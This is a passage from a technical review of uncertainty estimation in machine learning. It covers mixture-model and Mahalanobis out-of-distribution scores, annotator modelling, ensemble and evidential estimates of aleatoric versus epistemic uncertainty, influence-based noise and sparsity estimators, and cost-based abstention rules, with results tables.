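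Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested a joint mixture of this kind on simulated data with two features and two overlapping classes. It was reasonably well calibrated where data were dense and highly uncertain far from the data. With few training examples, its probabilities far from the data were close to 0.5, as the uniform prior implies, but they drifted towards 1 as the training set grew to 10,000 examples. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect numerical errors, because the program divides one tiny density by another, but they don't rule out a fault in the method itself.

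In another test, both classes had the same distribution, so every label was a coin toss. Far from the data, the mixture had a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, as the uniform prior implies. The Gaussian process also predicted about 0.5, but its uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere because the program had fitted a prior variance close to zero. On training sets of up to 2,000 examples, the mixture was the only one of six methods to get both the mean and the standard deviation right.

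A single input with a high new-cluster probability is weak evidence of a new class. *DP-BOA* decides for each input as it arrives, but a system can also wait for similar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a system that sorts messages by the user's intent. It sets aside messages that don't match any known intent well enough, fits a second mixture to them, and creates a new label only for clusters that are large and coherent enough.

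### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Many systems detect unfamiliar inputs with a simpler score. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k is

$$M_k(x)=(x-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the class mean and Σ is the average covariance within classes. With one feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the mean. With several, it also allows for correlations between them.

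The relative Mahalanobis score compares each class distance $M_k(x)$ with the distance $M_0(x)$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The score is the largest value of $M_0(x)-M_k(x)$ over the classes, and a low score means the input is unfamiliar. In the one-feature example, the pooled data have mean 2 and variance 5. The score is 0.8 at the centre of either class, −4 midway between them and −15.2 at 9. It clearly separates the distant input from the other two, but class overlap also lowers the score.

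Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, show that the score approximates the new-cluster probability of a Gaussian mixture whose classes share a covariance. The log-odds that an input belongs to a known class are

$$\log\sum_k\frac{n_k}{\bar n}\,\frac{p(x\mid\text{class }k)}{p(x\mid\text{new})}-\log\frac{a}{\bar n},$$

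where $\bar n$ is the average class size. The approximation takes four steps:

1. With many examples per class, p(x | class k) is close to a Gaussian with the class mean and the shared covariance.
2. If the class means are much more spread out than the examples within a class, p(x | new) is close to the pooled Gaussian.
3. The logarithm of the ratio between these two Gaussians is half of $M_0(x)-M_k(x)$, plus a constant.
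4. Replacing the sum over classes with its largest term gives half the relative Mahalanobis score, plus a constant.

For K classes of equal size, Linderman and colleagues prove that under these conditions the error is, with high probability, at most log K plus a small amount. The log K comes from the last step and matters when several classes fit the input equally well. A tie between two classes adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that the input is familiar, so the mixture is slightly less likely than the distance score to mistake an ambiguous input for a new one.

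### Classes with different spreads

The shared covariance can matter greatly. If class A had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the input at 9 would be three standard deviations from A's mean and five from B's. It would then be about a thousand times as probable under A as under B. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found larger differences than sampling error would explain.

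Estimating each class's covariance separately takes many examples per class, so Linderman and colleagues use hierarchical models, in which each class has its own covariance but a prior pulls it towards the average, with a strength determined by the data. The full model estimates every variance and correlation, while the diagonal model estimates only a variance for each feature. The coupled diagonal model adds a scale factor for each class, because a class that varies more than average in one feature tends to do so in the others.

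In simulations with two features and 20 examples in each of ten classes, the hierarchical models clearly outperformed the relative Mahalanobis score when the covariances differed a lot. The gains on image embeddings were smaller. The next table uses the same percentage measure as the NUQ image tests, on which random guessing scores 50. "Near" images resemble the training images more than "far" ones.

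| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.3 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Mixture, full | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
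| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

The mixture with a shared covariance performs almost exactly like the relative Mahalanobis score, as the proof predicts. The full model is about one point better on CIFAR-10, and the coupled diagonal model is one point better on the near ImageNet images but two points worse on the far ones. None of the hierarchical models helps on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they classify familiar images with about 77% accuracy, compared with 80% for the shared covariance.

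The full model does badly on ImageNet because the embeddings have 768 features, so one covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and there are only about 1,300 training images per class. When Linderman and colleagues reduced the number of features, the full model's detection stopped improving at about 128 features.

### How the prior changes the answer

An input at 7 in the one-feature example is three standard deviations from class B. Its new-cluster probability is 14% if a = 1 and 61% if a = 10. In the log-odds formula, a appears only in the last term, so changing it moves the threshold but does not change the ranking of inputs. Changing a therefore does not affect the comparison in the table above, but it strongly affects a rule that abstains when the new-cluster probability exceeds 50%.

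The seating rule also makes new clusters rarer as the training set grows. With a = 1 and a million examples, the prior probability of a new cluster is one in a million, even if 5% of the cases in use are of a new kind. Anyone who can estimate that share can choose a to match it. For 100 training examples and a share of 5%, a should be about 5.3.

The base distribution is harder to set, and it can change the ranking. If its standard deviation is 100 instead of 10, the input at 7 has a new-cluster probability of 1.8% instead of 14%, because the same probability is spread over a wider range. This effect multiplies across features, so with 768 features, a new-cluster density only 1% wider in each direction is about 2,000 times lower near its centre. For the CIFAR tests, Linderman and colleagues set the base covariance from the class means, but on ImageNet the shared-covariance mixture did better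 with the covariance of all the data.

Some embeddings avoid part of this problem because they have length one and so lie on a sphere. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) spreads unknown identities evenly over the sphere and gives them a fixed total prior probability. This leaves no width to choose, and the prior probability of an unknown does not shrink as training data accumulate. The method still assumes that unknown identities are equally likely to appear anywhere on the sphere.

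The Gaussian shape is also an assumption, and training a network doesn't guarantee it. If a class has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the mixture will wrongly assign its rarer members to new clusters. If a class consists of two separate groups, a single Gaussian will cover the gap between them, and the model will treat unfamiliar inputs there as familiar.

Even a correct new-cluster probability does not measure the chance of a wrong prediction. The input at 9 might be an unusual member of B, and then predicting B would be right. If the known classes cover every possibility, such as having a disease or not having it, a new cluster can't be a new class, and the only question is whether the known pattern still holds in that cluster. This is one reason the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from the best score for predicting regret.

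### Grouping annotators with similar errors

The same prior can also group annotators. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (Moreno, Artes-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) uses it to combine labels from many annotators when each has labelled only a few items. The paper describes each annotator's errors with a confusion matrix, the noise matrix from earlier applied to one person. A few labels are not enough to estimate a separate matrix for each annotator, but a majority vote does not account for differences in skill.

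In the seating rule, annotators are the customers and groups with similar errors are the tables. As a approaches zero, everyone shares one matrix and the result is a majority vote. As a grows without limit, everyone gets a separate matrix. Values in between give a compromise, for which Moreno and colleagues repeatedly resample each annotator's group and each item's true label, given the current values of the rest. The members of a group have identical matrices in one version of the model and similar matrices in the other.

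They tested both versions on four public two-class datasets. The tasks were to tell two bird species apart in photographs, judge whether one sentence follows from another, judge whether a headline is emotionally positive or negative, and say which of two events came first.

| Task | Items / annotators | Majority vote | Separate matrices | Identical within groups | Similar within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
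| Birds | 108 / 39 | 75.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 800 / 164 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Headlines | 100 / 38 | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| Events | 462 / 76 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The differences between separate matrices and groups are small: grouping did better by four headlines and two sentence pairs, and worse by one bird photograph. When Moreno and colleagues deleted labels at random, the advantage of grouping grew on the sentences and headlines. On the headlines, separate matrices eventually did worse than a majority vote, while both grouped versions still did better than it. On the other two tasks, grouping made no significant difference to accuracy.

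The groups also show how annotators differ. Among the bird annotators, the version with similar matrices classed about 15% as experts and 36% as people who recognised blue grosbeaks but often got indigo buntings wrong. The other half gave nearly the same answer to every photograph. This version found 2 to 3 groups per dataset on average, whereas the version requiring identical matrices found between 3.5 and 11.

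Moreno and colleagues assume that every item has one true label. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Ten people judged whether each of 3,000 social media comments on immigration was racist. All ten agreed that 5.2% of the comments were racist and that 23.8% were not, and each person called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist. A model with a Dirichlet process prior divided the ten people into two groups and gave every comment a separate severity score for each group. The two scores had a correlation of 0.60.

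Disagreement between such groups is label noise for a model whose input doesn't include who gave each label, and more labels from the same mix of people won't remove it. Recording the annotator's group would remove part of it, as the blood test did for the crowded input. With only ten annotators, though, the number of groups is uncertain.

### Features that mislead annotators and classifiers

Errors also depend on the item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) describes each item by a fixed set of properties, including its difficulty and how easy its answer is to guess. Stinson and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Nonparametric Bayesian inference of item-level features in classifier combination*, instead infer the features that affect the errors, without fixing the number of features in advance.

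Their prior is the Indian buffet process, a relative of the Dirichlet process that lets an item have several features at once. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019) describes it with customers as items and dishes as features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, with average γ. Customer j then takes each earlier dish with probability $m/j$, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and tries γ/j new dishes on average. If six of nine photographs are blurred, two are backlit and γ = 2, the tenth is blurred with probability 0.6 and backlit with probability 0.2, and it can be both. It also has 0.2 new features on average.

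Shared features can explain why annotators or classifiers make the same mistake. If blur makes buntings look like grosbeaks, ten matching labels on a blurred photograph are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Stinson and Kriegeskorte compared their model with existing models on crowdsourced labels and on combinations of neural networks. The Kriegeskorte lab's page *Patrick Stinson* reports state-of-the-art performance on benchmark datasets for this line of work.

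## How well neural network estimates separate the two

An ordinary neural network classifier outputs one probability per class, and these can be the same for the crowded and the isolated input. Separating noise from sparsity requires a second number, which researchers obtain by comparing several networks, training a network to output counts, or measuring how densely training examples surround the input's embedding.

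### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and makes many predictions for each input, switching off a random part of the network each time. Both methods produce a set of probability vectors, which replaces the posterior in the entropy formula. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

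If four networks all give an input a probability of 0.5, total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If two networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic. Ideally, networks disagree where the training data leave the answer open and agree elsewhere. But all members of an ensemble learn from the same labels, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training, not how much the predictions would change with a different draw of noisy labels.

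In a second approach, each network outputs a mean and a variance for each class's score. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, extended this approach from dropout to ensembles and other sampling methods. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the means. To turn either estimate into an entropy, the method draws scores from a normal distribution with that variance, centred on the average of the networks' means. It then converts the draws to probabilities, averages them and takes the entropy.

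Label noise can raise the epistemic estimate through the shared mean. If an input's label is equally likely to be either of two classes, both classes have the same average score and a final probability of 0.5, whatever the variance. The epistemic entropy is then 1 bit even if all the networks agree, and collecting more data does not lower it.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tried the method on photographs of faces, with ten annotators per face naming the emotion. On the five faces that divided the annotators most, the aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the votes. The epistemic probabilities varied much more between methods. Flipout, which draws the network's weights from learned normal distributions, gave no epistemic uncertainty for any of the five faces.

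### Networks that output counts

Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution in a single pass. In the usual design, which Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) describe in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, the network gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, and the class's count is $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. With a total count of $\alpha_0$, the probability of class k has

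$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha_k(\alpha_0-\alpha_k)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

The right counts would be 51 and 51 for the crowded input and 1 and 1 for the isolated one. The network has to learn these counts from single labels, but Bengs and colleagues proved that minimising a loss on single labels does not produce the right width. One common loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution and adds λ times a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. If the network can fit each input separately, the counts that minimise this loss are $1+\theta_k/\lambda$, where $\theta_k$ is the share of the input's labels in class k. With λ = 0.1, an input with one positive label gets the counts 11 and 1, while an input with 50 positive and 50 negative labels gets 6 and 6. The total is 12 in both cases because it depends on λ, not on the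 number of labels.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki show that training can fail badly when there are many classes and few examples. In one run where the penalty was not phased in gradually, the network raised the evidence for every class equally. Its accuracy fell to chance, but $\alpha_0$ grew without limit, so the counts implied almost no epistemic uncertainty.

A proposed alternative fits the Dirichlet distribution to the outputs of an ordinary ensemble. With two classes, if the networks' predictions have mean m and variance v, the total count is m(1 − m)/v − 1. Four networks, two predicting 0.99 and two predicting 0.01, have a total count of 0.04, and networks that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 have a total count of 99. Fitting to an ensemble makes training more stable, but the counts still measure only disagreement between networks.

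Posterior networks (PostNet) set the count for each class by estimating the density of that class's embeddings, multiplying it by the number of training examples in the class, and adding a prior count. An even mix of two labels in a crowded region yields two large counts, while an empty region adds almost nothing to the prior counts. In this formula, label noise doesn't lower the total count as sparsity does, although it can still distort the embeddings.

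Evidential networks and PostNet were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs in the ImageNet tests from *probly*, a software package for comparing such methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026). They were also worse than a single ordinary network at choosing when to abstain.

### Density combined with softmax entropy

DDU fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the network's embeddings and uses the density of training embeddings around the input as the epistemic score. The aleatoric score is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the network's ordinary output. This entropy is meaningful only where the density is high, because elsewhere there are no nearby labels to determine the probabilities.

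Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this by training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, mixed with generated digits that could be read as either of two numbers. They used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy alone could not reliably distinguish ambiguous digits from clothing. Density was high for both clear and ambiguous digits and low for clothing, so the two scores together could separate all three groups.

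The ambiguous digits' embeddings lay in a dense region because the training data included those digits. In a dataset with few such images, an ambiguous digit may fall between two class Gaussians and look unfamiliar, like the input midway between two classes in the Mahalanobis example. Label noise can also change the density score by altering the embeddings the network learns.

### High correlations and a reply

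Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first large comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and, using pretrained networks, on ImageNet. For the twelve methods that produce a distribution over label probabilities, they used the entropy formula to compute aleatoric and epistemic scores, then measured the rank correlation between the two across the test images. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the images in the same order.

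On ImageNet, the correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different decomposition gave similar results. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture the same notion of uncertainty in practice.

They recognise that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and so also have higher epistemic uncertainty. To estimate how much, they correlated human disagreement with the models' epistemic scores and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The true figure is probably higher, because the many ties in the human labels and the errors in the epistemic scores both lower the measured correlation.

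A useless score can also have a low correlation with another score, since random numbers correlate with nothing. The benchmark's best candidate for a separated pair was an ordinary network's output and a Mahalanobis score, which had a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting mildly corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement. But it was the only method tuned on that kind and strength of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger. DDU was the worst at detecting mild corruption, with a 67.5% chance of scoring a random corrupted image above a clean one.

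The main reply to the finding that the estimates are correlated is that the true quantities are too. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used the roughly fifty human labels per image in CIFAR-10H to calculate the true quantities, as Bayes risk and regret, and found a correlation of 0.87. On the image sets in DCIC, the correlation was at most 0.62.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for two images. If every annotator chose "cat" for the first, its aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the network's regret under log loss is 0.01 bits. If the annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the second, its aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and the regret is 2.3 bits. A network trained on single labels is overconfident most often on ambiguous images, so aleatoric uncertainty and regret are high on the same images.

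De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) argue in general terms, in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, that if the true values are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be too. High correlation therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed, and a figure of 0.87 makes failure hard to detect this way on CIFAR-10. High correlation doesn't show that the estimates are good either, because two copies of the same score would also be highly correlated.

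### Changing noise and sparsity separately

De Jong and colleagues got around the correlation in two experiments by changing one cause and holding the other fixed. In the first, they increased the share of a dataset used for training from 1% to 100%, which should lower the epistemic score without changing the aleatoric score. In the second, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, expecting this to raise the aleatoric score without changing the epistemic score.

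Each experiment gives a correlation between each average score and the model's error rate. This correlation should be 1 for the score that ought to change and 0 for the other. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error averages the four departures from these targets, so 0 is perfect. The next table gives its average over two image datasets, a dataset of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. "Score variance" is the approach with a mean and variance for each class's score. DropConnect is like dropout but switches off individual weights.

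| Method | Score variance | Entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The entropy formula separated the two better with every method. With score variances, shuffling the labels raised the epistemic score about as reliably as the aleatoric one, as expected from the shared mean. With the entropy formula, the epistemic score changed much less. Its larger fault was that the aleatoric score usually rose as the training set grew. When data are scarce, each network can fit its few examples and predict with too much confidence, so the average entropy is too low.

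The result was clearest for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic score tracked the error caused by small training sets almost perfectly and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the error caused by label noise. Its aleatoric score tracked both kinds of error. De Jong and colleagues therefore disagree with the general claim that the scores can't be separated, because in this case only the aleatoric score failed to distinguish the two sources of error.

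Pretraining changed the outcome. When three networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on CIFAR-10, the correlations that should have been 0 were both above 0.9. The networks shared a starting point and barely disagreed, so the epistemic scores were very small. Correlation ignores the size of a change, so a score that rises steadily from 0.010 to 0.011 counts as a complete failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

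Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured the size of the leak. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic score on clean test images by the percentage change in the aleatoric score. A ratio of 0 means no leak, and 1 means that both scores changed by the same proportion.

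Two of the set-ups learned a probability distribution over all the network's weights. The third kept a pretrained network fixed and learned a distribution only over the weights of a new final part. The epistemic score is mutual information.

| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, all weights | CIFAR-10, all weights | CIFAR-10, final part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.34 |
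| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.74 |

With all weights uncertain, there was almost no leak by this measure, and dropout averaged 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST. With the fixed network, the epistemic score rose about as fast as the aleatoric one. Toure and Stephens attribute the difference to how the network was trained and suggest it also explains much of the correlation in the 2024 benchmark.

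The evidence for this is incomplete. The CIFAR-10 network with uncertain weights throughout was small and had a different architecture, so it differed in more than its training method. Pretraining also can't explain all of the benchmark's high correlations, because they were even higher on CIFAR-10, where, according to de Jong and colleagues, the networks were trained from scratch. When the aleatoric score starts near zero, a small ratio can still mean a sizeable change in the epistemic score. For example, if the aleatoric score grows tenfold, a ratio of 0.02 means the epistemic score changes by 18%.

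### When noise should raise the epistemic score

Some rise in estimated epistemic uncertainty is legitimate when labels are noisy, because noisy labels take more data to average out. The expected size of the rise depends on the measure. With a uniform prior and four labels, the posterior standard deviation is 0.14 if the labels all agree and 0.19 if they split evenly, but mutual information only rises from 0.10 to 0.11 bits. A score based on variance should therefore increase clearly with noise, while mutual information should hardly change under this prior.

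Mutual information can rightly rise with label noise if the model assumes that each input has one true class. Without label errors, a single positive label settles the class and leaves no epistemic uncertainty. If the model accounts for 30% of labels being flipped, the same label leaves a 30% chance that the true class is negative. The next recorded label then has 0.10 bits of mutual information with the true class, and further labels would remove the remaining epistemic uncertainty.

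The rise in the score is an artefact if it persists however many labels are added. This happens with the entropy based on score variances, which stays at 1 bit when labels are assigned by coin toss. Fixed pretrained features may cause another artefact because, as Toure and Stephens point out, they were not trained to give meaningful variances. Checking whether a rise is legitimate would require adding equally noisy data and seeing whether the score falls. De Jong and colleagues varied noise and dataset size in separate experiments, and Toure and Stephens varied only noise, so neither study shows whether the rise is legitimate.

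Extreme noise can also hide epistemic uncertainty. In the entropy formula, total uncertainty has a fixed maximum, so an input with the highest possible aleatoric score must have an epistemic score of zero. When de Jong and colleagues shuffled all the labels, the epistemic score fell.

Language models complicate this further because they can learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) studied this in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, using a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each input listed up to 32 worked examples of an arithmetic rule, $z=ax+by$ modulo a fixed number, and the network had to infer the hidden a and b and answer a new case. At test time, Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the example answers with random numbers.

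Adding noise lowered accuracy and raised the aleatoric score, but it also raised the epistemic score. The epistemic score rose more with a Laplace approximation for the last layer only than with IVON, which learns a distribution over all the weights. Part of the rise could be legitimate, because the network had trained on correct examples, so a list with wrong answers was also an unfamiliar input. The difference between IVON and Laplace suggests that the approximation also accounts for some of the rise.

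The aleatoric score is hard to interpret here as well. It fell as Qchohi and Rossi supplied more worked examples, so part of it reflected uncertainty about a and b that more data could remove. The entropy formula counts only uncertainty about the network's weights as epistemic. If every sampled network is equally uncertain about the rule, the formula counts that uncertainty as aleatoric.

### A noisy class and a missing class

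Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, accept that noise adds to epistemic uncertainty and try to estimate how much of it comes from noise and how much from sparse data. Their two estimators come from linear regression, and both can be computed from the same trained network. Each estimates how much a prediction would vary if the training data had been different.

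The first step is to approximate the trained network by a linear model. If the weights change slightly, the output changes roughly in proportion to its gradient, the vector of its sensitivities to each weight. This gradient, φ(x), serves as the list of features for input x. In the linear model, moving the label of training example i by one unit moves the prediction at x by

$$a_i(x)=\phi(x_i)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

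where Φ contains the gradients of all training examples and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. We can call $a_i(x)$ the influence of example i on x.

The first estimator, Ho, assumes that labels are equally noisy everywhere (statisticians call such noise homoscedastic):

$$\text{Ho}(x)=\hat\sigma^2\sum_i a_i(x)^2.$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared error on the training set. Ho is high when a few examples have a large influence on the prediction, as happens where data are sparse. The second estimator, HeC3, uses each example's own error:

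$$\text{HeC3}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)^2\,\hat u_i^2,\qquad \hat u_i=\frac{\hat e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Example i has error $\hat e_i$ and leverage $h_i$, which is the influence of its label on its own prediction. The product $a_i(x)\,\hat u_i$ is how much the prediction at x would change if we removed example i and refitted the linear model. HeC3 is the sum of the squares of these changes.

Dividing the error on a training example by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, corrects for memorisation. Suppose the network has almost memorised a wrong label, so that the error is only 0.02 and the leverage is 0.98. The corrected error is $0.02/(1-0.98) = 1$, about what it would have been had the network trained without that example.

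A simplified case shows what each estimator adds to the other. Labels are coded as +1 and −1, and the average squared error is 0.2. A crowded input depends on 100 examples with an influence of 0.01 each, and a sparse input depends on 4 with an influence of 0.25 each. If labels are coin tosses, the best prediction is 0, so the squared error is 1.

| Input | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, average noise | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
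| Crowded, coin-toss labels | 0.002 | 0.010 | 5 |
| Sparse, average noise | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |

The ratio HeC3/Ho compares the noise around an input with the average noise in the dataset, and the number of neighbours cancels out. It is in effect a kernel vote on squared errors, with weights from the network. A high ratio therefore points to noise. To find sparse inputs, we have to look at the size of Ho or HeC3, because a ratio near 1 doesn't distinguish them from ordinary crowded inputs.

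A modern network has so many weights that these matrices are too large to store, so Nodet and George approximate them one layer at a time. The approximation can produce leverages outside the range from 0 to 1, and they clip these to values just inside it.

For the main experiment, they created a noisy group and a missing group in the same training set:

1. Take MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and merge its ten classes at random into two new ones. One such task might be to tell tops from other garments.
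2. Choose one original class, such as trousers, and give all its training images random labels.
3. Choose another original class, such as bags, and delete it from the training set.
4. Train a network on the two new classes and compute Ho, HeC3 and their ratio for the test images.
5. Measure how often a random image from the noisy or missing class scores above a random image from outside it.

The averages over five runs are in the next table, where 0.5 is chance and the figures after ± show the variation between runs.

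| Dataset and class to detect | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| MNIST, missing | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, noisy | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST, missing | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 0.58 ± 0.23 |

The ratio identifies the noisy class almost perfectly on both datasets. Neither estimator finds the missing class as well, and the results on Fashion-MNIST vary widely between runs. A missing class may be easy to classify if similar garments remain in training and belong to the same merged class, so the results probably depend a lot on which class is missing.

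Ho scores noisy MNIST images above others 84% of the time, slightly more often than it does for images of the missing class, although Nodet and George describe it as insensitive to differences in noise. The formula averages the noise over the whole dataset, but the gradients come from a network trained on the random labels. Noise can therefore still affect the sparsity estimate through the features, as it can in DDU, so a high Ho alone does not show that data are missing.

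Next, they tested whether the scores predict which remedy helps. They continued training each network after either correcting the noisy class's labels or restoring the missing class, but not both. A test image counted as improved if its prediction went from wrong to right. The table shows how often an improved image had a higher score than one that did not improve. In their own table, Nodet and George label the last column's ratio Ho/HeC3, but they recommend cleaning where HeC3 is high and Ho is low, which fits HeC3/Ho.

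| Dataset and remedy | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean the labels | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, add the missing class | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean the labels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, add the missing class | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Cleaning helped the cases with a high ratio, but this partly repeats the detection result, since cleaning one class mostly improves predictions for that class. For adding data, the ratio was worse than either estimator alone on MNIST and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST, by much less than the variation between runs. The experiment supports using the ratio to decide which labels to check, but it gives little help in deciding where to collect more examples.

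The set-up also makes noise easier to find than usual, because the labels for an entire class are fully random, while real errors are more often scattered or confined to borderline images. The estimators assume squared error, so Nodet and George trained their classifiers as regressions on +1 and −1 and left the version for ordinary softmax classifiers to later work.

Nodet and George tested how well the estimators and an ensemble of ten networks ranked wrong predictions above right ones on unaltered CIFAR-10. With one architecture, the ensemble scored 0.88, HeC3 0.86 and Ho 0.85. With another, the ensemble led by 0.80 to 0.75. The estimators took minutes to compute, while the ensemble took hours. When the estimators used only the last layer's weights, Ho fell to 0.67 on the first architecture while HeC3 stayed at 0.82, so the version that takes the least compute has a much weaker sparsity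 estimate.

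## Which uncertainty an abstaining classifier should use

Current estimates of label noise and data sparsity only partly separate the two, but a classifier may not need to separate them to abstain well. Whether it does depends on how much harm a mistake causes and how much of that harm abstaining prevents.

### A fixed cost for abstaining

Suppose a classifier pays its usual loss when it predicts and a fixed cost λ when it abstains. Let T(x) be its expected loss at input x, and let C(x) be 1 if it predicts there and 0 if it abstains. Its average cost is

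$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x)\,T(x)+(1-C(x))\,\lambda\big].$$

Each input adds either T(x) or λ to the average, and the choice at one input doesn't affect what any other input adds. The policy with the lowest average therefore predicts when T(x) ≤ λ and abstains otherwise. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s.

The rule uses only total uncertainty, so its cause is irrelevant. With 0/1 loss and λ = 0.3, the rule abstains on both the crowded and the isolated input because each has a total uncertainty of 0.5.

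A limit on the number of abstentions leads to the same ranking, because withholding the inputs with the highest T removes the most loss. Hofman and colleagues prove that this order also gives the lowest loss on average over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier accepts three cases one at a time, and we average its selective risk after one, two and three cases. The first case counts in all three averages and gets a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83. The second gets 0.83 and the third 0.33. The case with the lowest expected loss should come first because the first position has the largest weight.

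### Matching the score to the loss

0/1 loss and log loss rank inputs by total uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but may rank them differently when there are three or more. Suppose a model gives one input the class probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first prediction has a higher chance of error (0.5 versus 0.4) but lower entropy (1 bit versus 1.37 bits). A system meant to minimize errors should withhold the first prediction, while ranking by entropy would withhold the second.

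Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests (ensembles of decision trees). In one dataset, CoverType, the task is to predict the type of forest on a piece of land from measurements such as elevation. The table shows the error rate on accepted cases, averaged over all coverage levels, for different scores used to decide which cases to withhold.

| Score | Based on log loss | Based on squared error | Based on 0/1 loss |
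|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Aleatoric | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
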